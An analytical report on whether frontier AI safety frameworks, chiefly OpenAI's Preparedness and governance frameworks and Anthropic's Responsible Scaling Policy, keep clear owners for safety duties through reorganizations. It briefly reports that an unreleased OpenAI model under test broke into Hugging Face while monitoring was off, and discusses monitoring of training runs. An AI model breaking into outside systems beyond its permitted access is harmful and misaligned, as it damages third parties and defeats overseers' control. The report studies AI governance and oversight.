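# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks bind through corporate reorganizations

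## What safety frameworks promise, and how a reorganization can affect them

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The risks are on the scale of a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help, or a model carrying out a cyberattack largely unaided. Examples of these frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that studies the safety of frontier models. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and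 some form of accountability, and eight set conditions for halting a model's development.

These promises depend on people to run the tests, read the results and hold back a release. A company can merge, split or close the teams, committees and posts those people work in. It can therefore leave its framework unchanged on its website while taking apart the structure that carried it out.

### An if-then commitment, step by step

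Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and delays the model until they are. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) contains a worked example about chemical and biological weapons.

The "if" is a tripwire capability: the model can advise a malicious person, question by question, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer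 that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it until it can.

Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is the hard part. The decisive experiment would be to give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes, either laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins or, most often, question sets that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. A developer can therefore leave a buffer by adding the safeguards once the capability looks near. The testers also need experience, time and resources, since a half-hearted attempt to draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe.

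Carrying out this one sentence of policy requires people in several jobs. Someone designs and runs the tests, and someone judges whether the results show that the model has the capability. Engineers build the safeguards, and others try to break them. Someone with authority over the release schedule has to stop the release when the policy requires it. A reorganization that removes any one of these people can leave the company unable to keep the commitment.

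OpenAI applied a commitment of this kind in September 2026, when in *Path to Astra* it designated its model Astra as the first to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of its framework. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. Two weeks before the designation, the journalist Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came near that threshold, so a developer can redraft a rule in the same weeks that a model triggers it.

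### From company policies to legal duties

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, describe it as the first framework of its kind. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a scoring rule, which it restated in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. Only models with a risk score of "medium" or lower after safeguards could be released to users, and only those at "high" or lower after safeguards could be developed further.

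At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set.

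In paragraph VI of the commitments, signatories undertake to keep their promises by, among other things, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so" (reproduced in full in AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They do not undertake to choose a particular kind of body or to keep the assignment stable. Under the preamble, signatories may change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs, including paragraph VI, but they will publicly explain the change and their reasons. On a plain reading, a signatory whose reorganization changes how it assigns safety duties owes the public an explanation, though nobody can compel it to give one because the companies signed "voluntary commitments". METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six signatories as having produced no framework, including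 Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Legislators have since turned part of this into law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Williams and Freund trace New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules to the same company documents.

Meanwhile, the companies have kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026. The early versions committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, of February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment had an escape clause in a footnote, so it was always weaker than many readers believed. An outsider who wants to know what a company has promised therefore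 needs the date of the framework as well as its name.

### Who can hold a duty

A responsible party is whoever a clause makes accountable for a duty. The frameworks contain four kinds, and a reorganization affects them differently.

The broadest is the legal entity, the company itself, which frameworks usually call "we". Every legal duty must fall on an entity, such as a company, that a regulator can fine or a court can hear a case against. But "we will test our models" is no particular employee's job until a manager assigns it.

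A named role is a position that a framework promises to keep filled. The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for ensuring the company carries out its policy. The role can continue after its holder leaves, and outsiders can ask who holds it now. Its value depends on what the holder has authority to decide and who can dismiss the holder.

Some companies prefer a standing committee, which their framework sets up to conduct reviews or make decisions. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board of four senior officers, including its general counsel. Such a committee continues when members leave, but it rarely does the testing itself, so it depends on others for evidence.

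That work falls to teams with the skills to test models and build safeguards. Teams are also the party that managers can rearrange most easily, since doing so may not require changing the framework.

Companies often combine several kinds of safety body. In its 2025 update, OpenAI listed a Preparedness team, which identifies and measures catastrophic risks; a Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that assesses those risks and makes recommendations to the leadership; and a Safety and Security Committee of the board, which can delay a release. Fulfilling the duty to keep a dangerous model off the market depends on all three. If OpenAI disbands the team, the two committees may still meet but have much less information to review.

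Outsiders often cannot tell who is responsible for managing risk under a company's safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. The study also found it unclear who makes final decisions or holds a veto. The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company that scored zero may still have a capable risk officer. But if it never disclosed the post, outsiders are unlikely to notice when a reorganization eliminates it.

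### What a reorganization does to a duty

Companies usually reorganize for reasons unrelated to safety. The effect on a safety duty depends on which part of the company changes.

A team may disappear as its members leave or move to other work. Management can then assign the team's duties to a named successor, delete the promise from the framework, or do neither. A deletion is at least visible to anyone who compares versions. If management does neither, the promise becomes an unassigned duty, one that remains in the text after nobody in the company is answerable for it. This can happen without bad intent, simply because the person who redraws the organization chart has not read the framework.

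When a company splits a team, a safety duty can suffer even if every member keeps a job and every documented task is reassigned. Suppose that one new group studies how a model might help an attacker and another runs the tests. Both can do their work well while nobody checks that the tests still match the threats, because the old team's head did that without anyone writing it down. A split also makes it easy to dispute whether the team still exists. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (August 2026), Constantin recounted a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, along with the company's reply, about the same reorganization, that the team remains.

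A merger or a change of legal form can change which entity "we" refers to in a safety framework. A buyer may have its own framework, or none. A company that reorganizes into several companies may leave the framework with one of them while another trains the models. Roles and committees can keep their titles but lose power, for instance when an officer who used to report to the chief executive now reports to a division head, or when a new parent company takes over release decisions. Whether a voluntary policy still applies depends mainly on whether the new entity has adopted it, because a promise that nobody could enforce against the old company is no easier to enforce against its successor.

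### Binding in practice and binding in law

A framework can be "binding" in practice or in law. A duty in the framework is binding in practice if people in the company still carry it out and it can still stop a decision there. It is binding in law if someone outside the company can enforce it or penalize its breach. A hypothetical case shows how a duty can be binding in one sense but not the other.

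Suppose a developer called Halden publicly promises that its biosecurity team will test every new model and that the company will release none the team has not cleared. No law on frameworks applies to Halden. The team finds that a new model gives dangerous advice. The head of product wants to launch anyway, but the chief executive holds the launch for a month while engineers fix the problem. The promise binds in practice but not in law, because if the chief executive had sided with the head of product, outsiders could only have complained.

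A year later Halden's home state passes a law requiring developers to comply with their published frameworks. That spring Halden also closes the biosecurity team to save money, moves its members to product work and forgets the promise on its website. It releases the next model untested. The duty is legally binding because the state can fine Halden, but it doesn't stop the company from releasing the model, and any fine would come after the release.

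Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its commitment to pause. It remained free to do so, and in an April revision of its policy it stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it thinks fit. The November pause is real restraint, but it is weak evidence of a binding duty, because new leadership, after a merger for example, could lift it without breaching the policy.

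A company's best-known safety document may not be the one that is legally binding. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as voluntary and leaves any further regulatory requirements to separate documents. Someone who finds a reassuring sentence in such a policy still has to check whether it also appears in the text that a regulator can enforce.

A board member, auditor, regulator or employee can put four questions to any framework, and they work best in this order:

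1. Who is responsible? For each duty, find the legal entity, role, committee or team that the framework names, and mark the duties that have no one beside them.
2. Who can abolish or overrule that party? A post that the chief executive can leave vacant offers less protection than one that only the board can remove.
3. Where did the duty go after the last reorganization? An answer needs a name and some recent work, such as a test report with a date on it.
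4. Who outside the company can enforce the duty, against which legal entity, and on the strength of which document?

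## Finding who each framework makes responsible

Developers rarely publish a list of their safety duties and who is responsible for each, so readers have to compile one by going through the framework sentence by sentence and asking who is supposed to carry out each promise. OpenAI is a useful example because it has published three frameworks and changed its wording about responsibility a great deal between them. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared in December 2023, and the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws, without replacing the second version.

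### Turning sentences into duties

The first step is to list every sentence in which the company commits someone to act. This leaves out most of a framework, since much of its text defines risks and explains the policy. Some commitments will appear more than once, sometimes with different subjects. On one page of its Preparedness Framework (Beta), OpenAI writes that "we" will test models continually. Ten pages later, it assigns the design and running of those tests to the Preparedness team. In such cases, the list should keep the more specific sentence.

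The next step is to strike out wording that binds nobody, such as "may" and "can", which give permission, and "strive", "aim" and "expect", which express a hope. For example, OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, the top level. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September 2026, it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI broke no promise on this point, because it had only stated an expectation.

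Finding who is responsible for each remaining duty means identifying who does the work, as distinct from who receives the result or rules on it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI writes that test results "are compiled into a Capabilities Report that is submitted to the SAG". The SAG, or Safety Advisory Group, only receives the report, though a quick reader may think it is responsible for it. OpenAI doesn't specify who compiles the report, either in that sentence or elsewhere in the document.

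The conditions on each duty need the same care. In that version, OpenAI promises to have outsiders test a model "when available and feasible" if OpenAI decides that the model warrants deeper testing, so it judges whether its own duty applies. In the beta, OpenAI had written that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, but it left the frequency to the SAG, the leadership and the board.

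### The 2023 beta: duties with a team's name on them

Under the beta, OpenAI planned to score each model from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It would keep the scores in a document called the Scorecard.

OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for the "on-the-ground work". The team had to design and run the tests, update the Scorecard and look for dangers outside the four categories. As models improved, it had to check that the lines between risk levels still made sense and forecast when a model might cross one. It had to report monthly to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board. It also had to collect proposals for safeguards from other teams, manage safety drills (rehearsals for a fast-moving emergency) and help arrange the outside audits.

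One of OpenAI's two imagined scenarios shows how much would start with this team. Its members discover a much better way of prompting a model, redo their estimates, and forecast that the company's next model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. They put the forecast in their report and ask the SAG to treat it urgently. The SAG accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees, so OpenAI must tighten security against theft and may not continue training that model until safeguards will keep its risk score at high or below.

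The SAG then consults other teams and proposes safeguards, which the chief executive approves and the board does not overrule. The Preparedness team retests the model every month, with and without the safeguards, and an outside audit confirms its finding before development reaches the dangerous stage. Nobody in this scenario would discover the problem without the Preparedness team.

OpenAI named five other teams in the beta but gave a separate duty to only one of them. The Security team had to assess and put in place protections against the theft of high-risk models. Safety Systems, Superalignment and Policy Research appear only as examples of teams whose advice the Preparedness team would collect, and Trustworthy AI appears as its partner in arranging audits. If OpenAI had closed any one of the three advisory teams, every duty in the beta would still have had a team responsible for it, but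 closing Preparedness would have left most of the technical work without one.

Above the teams, the SAG judged the evidence and its chair sent a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear in many frameworks who decides, but OpenAI clearly names the decision-maker in both versions of its framework.

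Even so, the beta's two most important rules, the score limits for releasing a model and for developing it further, used only "we" for whoever was responsible. Since the leadership made all decisions by default, a reader can infer that the chief executive would apply these rules. But OpenAI never made anyone responsible for noticing that a release was about to break one.

### The 2025 version: a committee, a chief executive and "we"

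OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, cutting the scale to two levels, High and Critical. The process now centers on a Capabilities Report, which covers what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which covers how OpenAI will keep those abilities from causing severe harm. The SAG reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision.

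OpenAI does not name the Preparedness team anywhere in the document's 21 pages. Apart from "red-teaming", which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, the word "team" appears three times. A footnote refers to information from "OpenAI teams", and a table of possible safeguards to "human monitoring teams". In the passage on capability thresholds, OpenAI writes that "our team develops or adopts evaluations", without identifying the team. The word "Preparedness" still appears in the framework's name and in a remark about "our Preparedness work". OpenAI also does not name the Security team or the other four teams it named in the beta.

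The Preparedness team still existed, and OpenAI listed it by name next to the two committees in the 2025 update on its voluntary commitments. So OpenAI had removed the name from the document that contains its promises but kept it in one that describes how the company works. The new framework's change log lists twelve key changes but not this removal, so a reader could find it only by comparing the two versions. Searching the announcement for "team" would not help either, because OpenAI uses the word there for the SAG, which it calls "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders".

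The 2025 version assigns most of the Preparedness team's old work to "we". In the beta, the team could ask the SAG to handle a report urgently, and now "we can request" it. "We" also compile the Safeguards Report, develop the threat models and review the framework at least once a year. The 2025 version drops safety drills, which OpenAI says it deprioritized in favour of continuously attacking and assessing its safeguards.

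The 2025 version also no longer promises the board a regular document from the people who run the tests. Previously, the Preparedness team's monthly report was to go to the SAG, the leadership and the board at the same time. Now the Capabilities Report goes to the SAG, whose members the leadership appoints. The SSC gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports from the leadership. It can probably still see anything it knows to ask for.

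OpenAI also added duties to those in the beta. The SAG must now approve the threat models, which describe how a particular capability could lead to mass harm. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The leadership is responsible for resourcing the work, and OpenAI commits to investigating reported breaches of the policy. A member of the SAG might well prefer this text to the beta because it describes the committee's job far more fully.

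### Counting the duties

A count of both documents puts numbers on the change. It uses these rules:

- One duty is one task that OpenAI says someone does, will do, should do or is responsible for. Permissions, aims and expectations do not count, and neither do rules about who sits on a committee.
- A duty that OpenAI repeats counts once, under the most specific party it names anywhere in the document.
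- The steps of a single procedure count together, as does the whole list of security controls for High models.
- Worked scenarios, illustrative tables and notes on past changes do not count. Nor does work by outside auditors, though arranging that work does.
- The SAG chair's duties count as the SAG's, and the board counts as a standing committee. "Our team" counts as the company, because nobody can tell which team it is.

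| Responsible party | December 2023 beta: 25 duties | April 2025 version: 33 duties |
|---|---|---|
| Named team | **11.** Preparedness: research; tests and Scorecard; unlisted dangers; risk levels; forecasts; monthly report; collecting safeguard proposals; managing drills; arranging audits; upkeep of the framework. Security: protecting high-risk models | **0** |
| Standing committee | **6.** SAG: overseeing risk assessment; urgent cases; judging evidence; sending recommendations; calling for drills. Board: oversight | **11.** SAG: overseeing the framework; approving threat models; evidence on emerging risks; doubtful cases of coverage; Capabilities Reports; adequacy of safeguards; recommendations on release; longer-term recommendations; changes to the framework; urgent cases. SSC: oversight |
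| Named role (chief executive or designee) | **2.** Final decisions; overseeing safeguards | **2.** Final decisions; resources |
| The company ("we", "OpenAI") | **5.** Release limit; development limit; evidence that a critical-risk model is aligned; systems for monitoring misuse; access for outside researchers and governments | **19.** Choosing risks to track; threat models; developing tests; running tests; work on emerging risks; keeping up with ways of drawing out abilities; picking models to test during development; choosing safeguards; Safeguards Report; rechecking doubtful safeguards; release limit; development limit; security controls; records; investigating breaches; publishing results; outside tests of models; outside tests of safeguards; yearly review |
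| Nobody | **1.** Recording reports and decisions | **1.** Compiling the Capabilities Report |

Teams held 11 of the 25 duties in 2023 and none of the 33 in 2025. The share that falls on the company as a whole, or on nobody, rose from 6 in 25 to 20 in 33. Someone else applying the same rules might divide the duties differently and get slightly different totals. They would still find no team duties in 2025, because that count depends only on whether the document assigns a duty to a team by name.

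Under the beta, closing the Preparedness team would have forced OpenAI either to amend the framework, which meant sending a case through the SAG to the leadership, or to visibly leave ten duties without an owner. The 2025 version no longer names the team, so OpenAI can close, rename or divide it without breaching the framework or having to amend it. When the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, and OpenAI denied it, the company's compliance with its framework therefore did not depend on which account was true.

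There are good reasons to write a framework this way. Team names go out of date quickly, and a policy that needs an amendment after every reshuffle will soon be wrong. A promise by the whole company also survives any internal reorganization, because the company still owes the work no matter who does it. That helps a regulator, who will pursue the company anyway.

It does little to help a board member or an employee who needs to know whom to ask. An example came in the summer of 2026. Constantin reported that while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Monitoring was not running on the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what it could do.

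The beta made the Preparedness team responsible for forecasting how dangerous a model might become. In the 2025 version, OpenAI refers to "our forecasts" without saying who makes them. Nothing in the reporting connects the lapse to the wording, and a team assigned the job in writing could have made the same misjudgment. But under the 2025 version, a director who wanted to know who had made the estimate would have had to start with the chief executive, whereas the beta named a team.

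OpenAI has since made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The system samples every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It uses roughly 20% more computing. When such a rule appears in a published framework, the relevant clause is the one that specifies who receives the alarm and whether that person may stop the run.

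### The 2026 governance framework: two companies and a list of officers

OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so both documents apply, with different thresholds. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework follows the legal definitions, and the risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

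Unlike the earlier text, the new text names the legal entities behind "we". OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's SB 53 for covered models in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its board of directors oversees the risks for EU purposes.

Those companies assign fewer duties internally than the list of titles suggests. OpenAI names seven parties that may propose updates to the document: the SAG, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and "executive leadership". They are allowed but not required to propose updates, so a vacancy in any of these posts would leave no duty undone. The title "Head of Preparedness" is evidence that in May 2026 the company had such a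 post, or intended to have one. OpenAI does not write down what the person in that post must do or whom they lead.

Legal is the only internal department with an explicit continuing duty, which is to oversee updates to the document and determine which changes are necessary. OpenAI then presents material updates to the SSC and to the Irish company's board, and publishes the changes with its reasons within 30 days. For model testing, OpenAI names no department and writes either "we" or that models "undergo" evaluations.

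Two further assignments of responsibility are in other documents. For safety incidents, OpenAI relies on a separate response plan, which contains the procedures for judging an event's severity and alerting "appropriate internal teams". For release decisions, it writes that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved", without naming an approver, and refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail. That appendix gives the chief executive the final say.

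The cross-reference ties the governance framework, a legal document, to the voluntary Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting. If the new version gives release decisions to somebody else, responsibility under the governance framework will change even though its text hasn't. OpenAI's promise to publish changes within 30 days covers updates to the governance framework, so it might not apply to a change in the Preparedness Framework.

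The same tasks look like this across the three texts:

| Task | December 2023 beta | April 2025 version | May 2026 governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Preparedness team | "We", and an unidentified "our team" | "We" |
| Reporting the results | Preparedness team, monthly | Nobody for the Capabilities Report; "we" for the Safeguards Report | Nobody |
| Securing dangerous models | Security team | "We" | "OpenAI" and "we" |
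| Safety drills | SAG calls for them, Preparedness team manages them | Deprioritized | Absent |
| Arranging outside checks | Preparedness team, with Trustworthy AI | "OpenAI", if it thinks them warranted | "We", at the company's option |
| Advice on release | SAG | SAG | SAG |
| Decision on release | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Left to Appendix B of the 2025 version |
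| Oversight | Board | SSC | Board of OpenAI Ireland, for the EU |
| Upkeep of the framework | Preparedness team | "We" review it yearly; SAG reviews changes | Legal |
| Compliance with the law | No company named | No company named | OpenAI OpCo LLC; OpenAI Ireland Limited |

The SAG's advice on release is the only task in the table that is assigned to the same party in all three columns. Responsibility for producing the SAG's evidence moves from a team to "we" or to nobody.

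### Filling in the blanks

In a finished worksheet for the 2025 version, many rows give the doer as "we" or leave it blank. A blank usually means that someone does the work but is named in an internal document or known to a manager, and several kinds of reader have a way to find out who it is.

OpenAI lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Employees can also report a suspected breach, and OpenAI has committed to tracking and investigating such reports. An employee who suspects that no one is responsible for a duty any longer can therefore formally ask a specific question, such as who compiled the last Capabilities Report.

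Board members can do more, because the SSC can require information from the leadership. It could usefully ask for a single page listing the 19 "we" duties and the person currently responsible for each. If the leadership needs several weeks to fill it in, some of the duties probably had no clear owner.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to the SAG, along with the SAG's decisions and reasoning. An auditor with access to the company's files can compare the last few Capabilities Reports from before a reorganization with the first few from after it, checking who wrote them, how many people worked on them and which tests they ran. The comparison could show, for example, that one specialist now writes a report that six used to write, even though its title is the same. Reading the framework alone would not reveal that change.

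Outsiders have the least information about who is responsible. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major releases, the results in each category it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model, but not who did the testing or who judged the results. In the 2025 version, the SAG oversees the framework with an unnamed "safety organization leader". Sometimes a name becomes public by accident. In August 2026, while disputing the report about the Preparedness team, a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet that the leaders of OpenAI's cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement work all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. She is probably the "safety organization leader", and OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom this work reports.

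## Testing how durable a named role or committee is

Anthropic's policy depends on a named role, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and OpenAI's framework depends on a standing committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Either can keep its title through a reorganization but lose its influence. How easily that could happen depends on who appoints the officer or committee members, how long they serve, who can remove them, what happens during a vacancy, what they can block, and who can rewrite their responsibilities.

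The answers below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 8, 2026, and from the decision-making appendix (Appendix B) of OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*.

| Question | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's SAG |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Not specified | The chief executive or a designee, who also picks the chair |
| For how long? | Not specified | One year, renewable; the chair is expected to rotate |
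| Who can remove? | Not specified | Not specified |
| What happens in a vacancy? | Anthropic promises to maintain the position but sets no deadline for filling it | Not specified |
| What can the holder block? | A Risk Report, which the chief executive and the RSO must both approve | No release; the chief executive can decide without the SAG |
| Who can rewrite the job? | The chief executive and the RSO propose, the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The SAG reviews, the chief executive decides, the board may reverse |

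"Not specified" means the published text contains no rule. Either company may have one in an employment contract or a board resolution, which a director can ask to see, but an outsider has to assume that no such rule exists.

### What the RSO can do

Anthropic promises to "maintain the position of RSO", lists six duties for the holder and adds that there may be others:

1. proposing updates to the policy when needed;
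2. approving decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. overseeing how Anthropic implements the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources;
5. receiving and dealing with reports that the company may have broken the policy;
6. making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

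The sixth duty gives the RSO more power than it might seem to, because Anthropic ties many of its promises to phrases such as "significantly more capable" or "noteworthy changes", and whoever interprets those phrases often decides whether a promise applies. The third lets the RSO examine a commercial deal, which few safety staff can do. The fourth is weaker than it sounds, because overseeing the allocation of resources does not give the RSO a budget.

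The approval power works mainly through Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them. Company specialists draft the report, and colleagues critique it. The draft and the critique go to the chief executive and the RSO, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. On a plain reading, either can stop the report by refusing to sign. Anthropic does not set out what happens if they disagree.

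Once both have signed, they send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from the board that Anthropic set up to represent its public mission. The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after it is made.

The exception is when arguments about marginal risk play a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report as well. A company making such an argument accepts that its model is dangerous but reasons that releasing it adds little risk, because people can already get similar help from a rival's model. Any developer can make this argument by pointing to the others, and Williams and Freund note the temptation to claim that the added risk is small when it isn't.

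This is the strongest check in the policy, but there are two ways around it. Anthropic does not say who judges whether marginal risk played a "major role". Presumably the chief executive and the RSO do, although they are the people the check is meant to restrain. Anthropic handled a similar problem better in the same policy by counting a Risk Report as "significantly redacted" if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust thinks it is.

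The other way around the approval requirement is to release a model between Risk Reports. The board and the Trust approve these reports, but Anthropic does not issue one for each new model. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but does not state that the board or the Trust must approve that analysis.

Anthropic expanded the Trust's powers in April 2026. Version 3.2 of the policy allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report, required its approval of the reviewers, and made regular briefings a formal duty. Since 2023, when Anthropic introduced it, the Trust has also had the power to elect a growing share of the company's directors, so it may influence the board's votes more than the policy alone suggests. But Anthropic promises in the policy only to brief and consult the Trust, not to keep it in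 existence, and the Trust's survival depends on the company's corporate documents.

### What Anthropic leaves open

The RSO's power to refuse depends on the RSO keeping the job. Suppose the RSO declines to sign a Risk Report in March because the filters against weapons advice are too weak, and in April the chief executive appoints a new RSO, who signs. Anthropic would have complied with the policy, because it maintained the position throughout and both required people approved the report.

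The board might still find out. It receives the internal criticism along with the report, and a director who knew the old RSO would probably ask what had happened. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report a possible breach of the policy, but this may not cover an RSO who only refuses to sign, since that is not clearly a report of a breach.

Article 38 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars a company from dismissing or penalizing its data protection officer for doing the job, and requires the officer to report directly to the highest level of management. Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) neither protection.

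It also doesn't require the RSO to be independent of the work they approve. The RSO must be a staff member, and nothing prevents that person from also running research or owning shares that gain value with each successful release.

Vacancies are a smaller problem, because the promise to maintain the position most naturally means keeping it filled. On a strict reading, the company could not approve a Risk Report while the post was empty, which gives it a reason to fill the post quickly. However, the policy names no deputy and sets no deadline for filling the post. About once a year, Anthropic has an outside firm review whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. That review should catch a long vacancy, but possibly many months late.

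The rules for misconduct by the RSO are much more detailed. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously to a choice of recipients, at least one of whom must be an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly summary of all reports, whether or not the company has found them justified. In March 2026, Anthropic also published an updated procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation before they file a report. These rules clearly protect an employee who distrusts the RSO, but an RSO who distrusts the chief executive has to rely on goodwill or go to the board without an explicit rule for doing so.

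### Who has held the post

Anthropic created the role in the first version of its policy, in September 2023. Co-founder and chief technology officer Sam McCandlish held it for the first year. When the company published version 2.0 in October 2024, it announced that another co-founder, chief science officer Jared Kaplan, would take over. It also advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the work across teams, which suggests that the role had been too much work for someone with another full-time job.

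Alongside the new version, Anthropic described where it had fallen short under the old one. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to leave the promised safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in the scale of training. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe.

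Anthropic's published finding that it had run tests late and lacked a required safety margin is good evidence that the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) role was working, since someone had checked the company's conduct against its policy. Few other developers have published such a check. Anthropic's response was also a first sign of the role's limits. It dealt with the late tests partly by doubling the permitted interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work, and it stopped requiring the safety margin in that form. These changes may have been sensible, but they left the new RSO with less to enforce than his predecessor.

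Both men were founders with senior technical jobs. A founder can refuse the chief executive with less fear for his career than a hired compliance officer can. But a chief science officer is also partly responsible for producing the models whose release he has to approve, and the policy gives no guidance on that conflict.

It is harder to establish who holds the post now. Anthropic does not name the RSO in its policy. Its public log of changes, which runs to May 2026, shows no handover after 2024, but it also omits the 2024 handover, so a reader can't infer from it that Kaplan is still in place. A director or auditor can settle the matter by asking who approved Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and on what date. The company published the report in August, and the policy requires the RSO to approve it.

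### Why the SAG cannot block a release

OpenAI's committee, the SAG, has more definite terms than Anthropic's officer but less power. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints members to renewable one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the SAG needs to make.

When the SAG reviews a model's safeguards, it can express confidence in them and recommend release, ask for more testing, or find them inadequate and suggest something better. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The chief executive may reject the recommendation. OpenAI says the chief executive can also decide without the SAG taking part, so the SAG cannot "filibuster" a launch by delaying its report.

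There is a reasonable case for letting OpenAI's leadership act without the SAG's advice. A single decision-maker is easy to hold responsible, whereas a committee with a veto can let everyone involved blame somebody else. The chief executive may also need to tighten safeguards before a committee can meet. But the rule isn't limited to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer. OpenAI could have let leadership act alone to restrict a model and required the SAG's advice before releasing one.

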